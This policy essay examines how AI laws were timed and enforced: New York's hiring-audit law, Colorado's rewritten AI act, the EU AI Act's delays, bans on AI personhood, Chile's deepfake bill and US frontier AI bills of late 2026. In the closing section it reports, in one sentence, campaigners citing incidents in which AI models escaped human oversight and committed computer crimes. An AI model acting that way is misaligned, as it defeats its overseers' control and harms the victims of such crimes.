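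Auditors compare how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Under US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though a rejected woman might cite the figure in a discrimination suit.

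The figures are also not fully reliable. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems with the data the tests require, the groups they include and the ratios themselves. The city's rules let each auditor decide how to examine the software and what evidence to collect, so two audits of the same tool might not be comparable.

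In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, a study of employers' compliance with the law. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants.

Many of the employers that appear to be disobeying the law may be exempt from it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several is exempt, and each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its use. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". The word "solely" left a similar gap in Europe's right against automated decisions.

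18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9 percent if 200 did. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth. Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and withheld a bad result, since publishing it could help someone sue them.

The city's own enforcers had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations.

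The agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants to these employers often don't know software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

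A small change to the law would help more than extra inspections. If every large employer had to post either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool, posting neither would be a visible violation, and a false statement would give the agency something specific to investigate.

### Colorado rewrites a law before anyone can use it

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI. It covered software that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people's jobs, housing, education or health care. That wording was broader than New York's, because an employer couldn't avoid the law just by having someone confirm the software's choice.

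People would have had the right to be told about the software, correct wrong data and appeal a decision. Only the attorney general could have enforced these rights, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Developers and the companies using their software would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators couldn't agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that year, they agreed only to delay it to 30 June 2026.

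Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the act in federal court. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice later joined the suit on xAI's side, according to Enterprise DNA. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two texts, and the table adds details from other law firms.

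| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Makes an important decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | Must "materially influence" an important decision |
| Main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, a risk program, yearly impact assessments | Notices, disclosure and records |
| Detailed rules | The attorney general could write them | The attorney general must write them |
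| Liability | Each company at fault could owe the full amount | Each company owes its own share; developers answer only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation |
| Start | February 2026, then June 2026; it never applied | 1 January 2027 |

In early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the first vote, nobody in Colorado had been able to use a right under either act. The new act could be delayed too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit might postpone it, and LawFuel points out that the attorney general can't enforce it before writing the rules.

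Colorado replaced its law easily, as Collingridge would have wanted, but did so before any applicant had appealed a decision or any company had completed a required assessment. Legislators had only forecasts, lobbying and a lawsuit to guide them. The replacement may still be the better law, because it is cheaper for companies to follow and keeps part of the wide definition. But Colorado did not find out whether yearly assessments would have reduced discrimination.

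### The European draft that missed general-purpose AI

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, from practices it would ban to uses it would leave alone. A system's category depended mainly on the purpose its provider intended. For example, software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not.

This approach suits software with one job, but not a general-purpose model, which can write a poem, correct computer code or rank job applicants, depending on what the user asks. *Deepfakes, inteligencia artificial generativa y derecho a la integridad digital* (Diez Ringele, 2026) points out that the 2021 draft had no category for such models. OpenAI had been selling developers access to GPT-3 since 2020, so the drafters overlooked a product already on the market, though few members of the public had heard of it.

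The EU's governments and Parliament were still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The EU then "scrambled to modify" it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final act of 2024 distinguishes a model, such as GPT-3.5, from a system built on it, such as ChatGPT.

Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document them, whatever customers use them for. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than a set amount of computing, and the Commission can change that amount without a new act. Bennett Moses recommended this kind of arrangement.

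The EU was lucky not to adopt the Commission's 2021 proposal quickly, because technology would have overtaken part of the act within about a year. Chile's AI bill of May 2024 largely copies that proposal and therefore, as Diez Ringele explains, leaves out general-purpose models, even though ChatGPT had by then been public for a year and a half.

The EU also postponed much of the act. Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027 and gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The legislature had left that detail for later, as Chile did with brain activity.

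The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Nudification apps had existed since at least 2019, and their victims were easy to find. The EU therefore delayed duties aimed partly at harms that might happen while banning a harm that was already happening, and legislators evidently found it easier to agree on the ban.

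### What companies did in the meantime

If early laws work as signals, companies should have changed their products before these duties began. There is some evidence that they prepared, but most of it concerns paperwork.

The law firm Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* told employers that had been preparing for Colorado's first act to shift their planning to the second, so some had begun to prepare. But identifying which tools a law covers and drafting notices doesn't change how the tools rank people. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry also warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. This was a prediction by people who wanted a weaker law, and it is much weaker evidence than Sony's decision to keep its robot dog out of Illinois.

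New York's law led to at least one new product. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's firm, Eticas, developed software called ITACA_144 to automate the audits. This changed the technology for complying with the law, not the hiring software. An employer might have dropped a biased tool after seeing its audit, as the council wanted, but outsiders would see only that the employer had no audit on its website.

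The EU's rules for general-purpose models are a better candidate for a law that shaped the technology. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other developers signed a code of practice for meeting the rules, but Meta refused. The code includes commitments to assess severe risks. It probably made those commitments firmer, but several of the companies had begun publishing safety frameworks before the act applied to them, so it is hard to say how much they would have done anyway.

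Public anger can also change a product before a new law does. In January 2026 X restricted its Grok chatbot from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, after a worldwide outcry and after officials had opened several investigations. The EU's nudification ban was still months away. Existing laws and the threat of new ones presumably added to the pressure, but X might have done the same without the threat of new laws.

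Repeated delays probably make companies less likely to prepare when another state passes an early AI law with a start date two years away. A company that rebuilt its hiring software for Colorado's first deadline spent money on duties that never applied, an expense that a competitor avoided by waiting.

### Laws for AI that doesn't exist yet

Some states have legislated much further ahead. In 2022 Idaho prohibited granting personhood to AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a prohibition like Idaho's in 2024, with a longer list that includes plants, land and bodies of water. A 2025 Ohio bill would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and preventing them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

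Legal personhood means being able to own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies have it, so it doesn't depend on having a mind. Supporters of the bans on AI personhood worry that a developer could otherwise blame its software for an injury and leave the victim to sue a defendant with no money.

Legislators weren't always mainly concerned with AI. Utah's law came after campaigners called for giving the Great Salt Lake legal rights, and the legislature ruled out such rights for AI at the same time. The rest of Idaho's list suggests that legislators there, too, were thinking of rivers and animals at least as much as computers.

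For now, the state bans on AI personhood are redundant. Courts had already refused to treat AI as a person where the question came up. One federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law, and another held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to receive copyright. Neither court relied on a state ban. Idaho's refusal to recognize AI as a person probably hasn't led any developer to build its software differently.

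The bans may also miss the most practical route to something like personhood. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that existing company law could let software control a limited liability company that has no human owners. The company would already be a legal person, so a state wouldn't need to grant the software personhood. A legislature worried about unaccountable AI would do better to require a human behind every company.

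If someone one day shows that certain AI systems have interests that deserve protection, a state could repeal its ban as easily as any other statute. But campaigners would first have to win a vote, whereas without the ban they could start by asking a judge. Crootof and Ard's point about legal defaults applies here, though no one can say when or whether this default will matter.

Montana legislated early in the opposite direction with its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025. The act protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. A government body that restricts this must show that the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, one of the hardest tests in American law. The act also requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management policy.

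The Montana act creates an early right against the government, not against companies. A resident could cite it if a county tried to stop her from running a powerful AI model on her own servers, but it doesn't help anyone harmed by that model.

The act is weaker than it sounds because the right covers only "lawful purposes", so a use of AI that the state later made illegal might fall outside it. The act is also an ordinary statute, which the legislature can override with another. It is more likely to restrain counties and state agencies than the legislature. Its success would be very hard to observe, because the evidence would be restrictions that officials considered and dropped.

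### Chile's right to digital integrity

Chile is considering a bill that legislators introduced in August 2025. It would give everyone the exclusive right to control realistic AI imitations of their image, body and voice. Diez Ringele reports that anyone making such an imitation would need prior consent from the person imitated, who could withdraw it at any time.

The bill imposes duties and penalties, unlike Chile's constitutional amendment on brain activity. Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026) describes the version that the Chamber of Deputies approved in general in July 2026, with only two votes against. Platforms would have to label AI-generated content, remove reported material within 72 hours and appoint a legal representative in Chile. Private messages would be exempt. Fines would range from about 358 million to 716 million pesos, or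 roughly $380,000 to $760,000 at the July 2026 exchange rate. Heirs could act if someone recreated a dead relative without permission.

The vote settled only the general idea. The bill went back to the Chamber's committee on the future, science and technology for work on the details, and was still there in August 2026. It would also need the Senate's approval. Zecchetto (2026), in *Proyecto de ley para proteger la identidad digital de las personas*, found a consensus behind the idea but also obstacles ahead, much as happened with the bill on brain activity.

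The government has meanwhile turned to criminal law. In November 2026 it announced a bill to punish people who create or share sexual deepfakes without consent, with a heavier penalty if the offender is the victim's current or former partner, according to Cooperativa's *Con mi imagen no* (2026). The maximum sentence would be five years in prison, as BioBioChile's *Proyecto busca castigar con hasta 5 años de cárcel la creación* (2026) reports.

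The digital integrity bill comes too late to create an anticipatory right, because deepfakes are already common. But its drafters have struggled to describe the technology. Diez Ringele objects that the original bill governs the use of AI to make imitations but not the sale of the software. A company could therefore offer a face-copying app in Chile without breaking the law, even if its customers broke the law by using it. He also compares the 72-hour limit with the 48 hours that US platforms have under the Take It Down Act of 2025, and argues that most of the damage happens in the first hours.

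Some of these faults were easy to fix. The original text did not require labels and set fines of 100 to 1,000 monthly tax units, the inflation-adjusted amount that Chile uses for penalties. By the time of the vote, the bill required labels and set fines of 5,000 to 10,000 units. Legislators had studied existing deepfakes, which made it easier to judge how large a fine would matter to a platform.

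The new right might partly duplicate Chile's new data-protection law, which requires express consent to process biometric data, such as a face or voice, when technical processing makes it possible to identify someone. Diez Ringele acknowledges that a critic could consider this protection sufficient. But he cites research suggesting that victims would face practical limits, such as having to wait for a regulator to impose a sanction before claiming compensation. Existing criminal offenses also fit poorly, because some apply only if someone captured a real image.

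Chile's data-protection law also contains a version of Europe's right against automated decisions. As Diez Ringele quotes it, the right covers decisions "basadas en el tratamiento automatizado" (based on automated processing) that significantly affect a person, without the European requirement that they be based "solely" on such processing. Chilean courts may therefore avoid the long European argument over whether a clerk's involvement takes a decision outside the right.

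### The federal bills of late 2026

The US Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally joining her. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in early December, and three House members, one of them a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

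| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Advanced models; the July version varied the duties by the developer's size | Advanced models, which would need approval before release | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally |
| Who enforces it | A new Commerce Department regulator, relying on independent verifiers | A new Commerce Department regulator, relying on independent verifiers | A new Commerce Department regulator, with its own evaluators inside companies |
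| Who can sue | No private claim among its reported features | No private claim among its reported features | Third parties, over unintended actions by a developer's model |
| When duties start | Once the regulator has set up evaluations | Once the regulator has set up evaluations and licensing | Emergency halts almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
| How the rules can change | No binding federal safety standards; the regulator adjusts the evaluations | The regulator adjusts the evaluations | The government sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

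These bills would mostly create duties and public powers, not rights that individuals can invoke, so they resemble the embryo limit, with its licenses and inspectors, more than Chile's amendment. The SAFE AI draft is the exception, because its liability rules could give an injured outsider a claim against the developer.

None of the bills depends on describing a particular device. Each leaves most of the technical detail to a regulator, so Congress wouldn't have to vote again whenever developers changed their methods. But this only works if the regulator can keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an earlier blueprint for a federal pre-release test, warns that such a test binds developers only in proportion to the evaluating agency's capacity. An enforcer in New York has already lacked that capacity, which affected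 what it found.

The institute also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch. It suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently. This favors the SAFE AI draft's approach, although most of that draft's rules would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this "a very, very long wait" at the current pace of AI. Colorado planned a similar delay between passing its law and putting it into effect, and opponents used the time to replace the law.

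### Whether to act before the harm

The case for acting now comes partly from groups that campaign on AI risks. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other organizations in urging the Senate to adopt binding standards. They argue that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They also argue that if lawmakers wait for proof of the worst harm, it will be too late to repair it.

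They rely on more than prediction, citing incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. An opponent could reply that these incidents show a need for better computer security and are weak evidence about whether a catastrophe is likely, though that reply is weaker than it would have been before anything had gone wrong.

Adam Thierer, one of the best-known advocates of waiting, has called for a "learning period" in which Congress would hold back most new AI rules so that companies could experiment and officials could see which harms existing law fails to cover. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A learning period is reasonable if someone collects the evidence, but without audits or incident reports, legislators might know little more at the end than at the start.

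Andrew Freedman, who leads the organization Fathom, objects less to acting early than to locking in the rules early. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and recommends competing independent verifiers whom the government can hold to account. His proposal keeps the rules flexible, but Local Law 144 gives reason for caution about verifiers. Under that law, employers choose and pay their auditors, and the public still can't tell who complies.

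In July 2026, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who supports federal action, assessed the Great American AI Act, the long draft from which FRONTIER grew. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

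The first FRONTIER Act reduced this problem but did not remove it. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. If Congress had chosen badly, no state could have tried something better in those areas. All three of the current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a mistake by Congress would do less harm. But developers would have to follow several sets of rules and would have more reason to keep suing states, as xAI did in Colorado.
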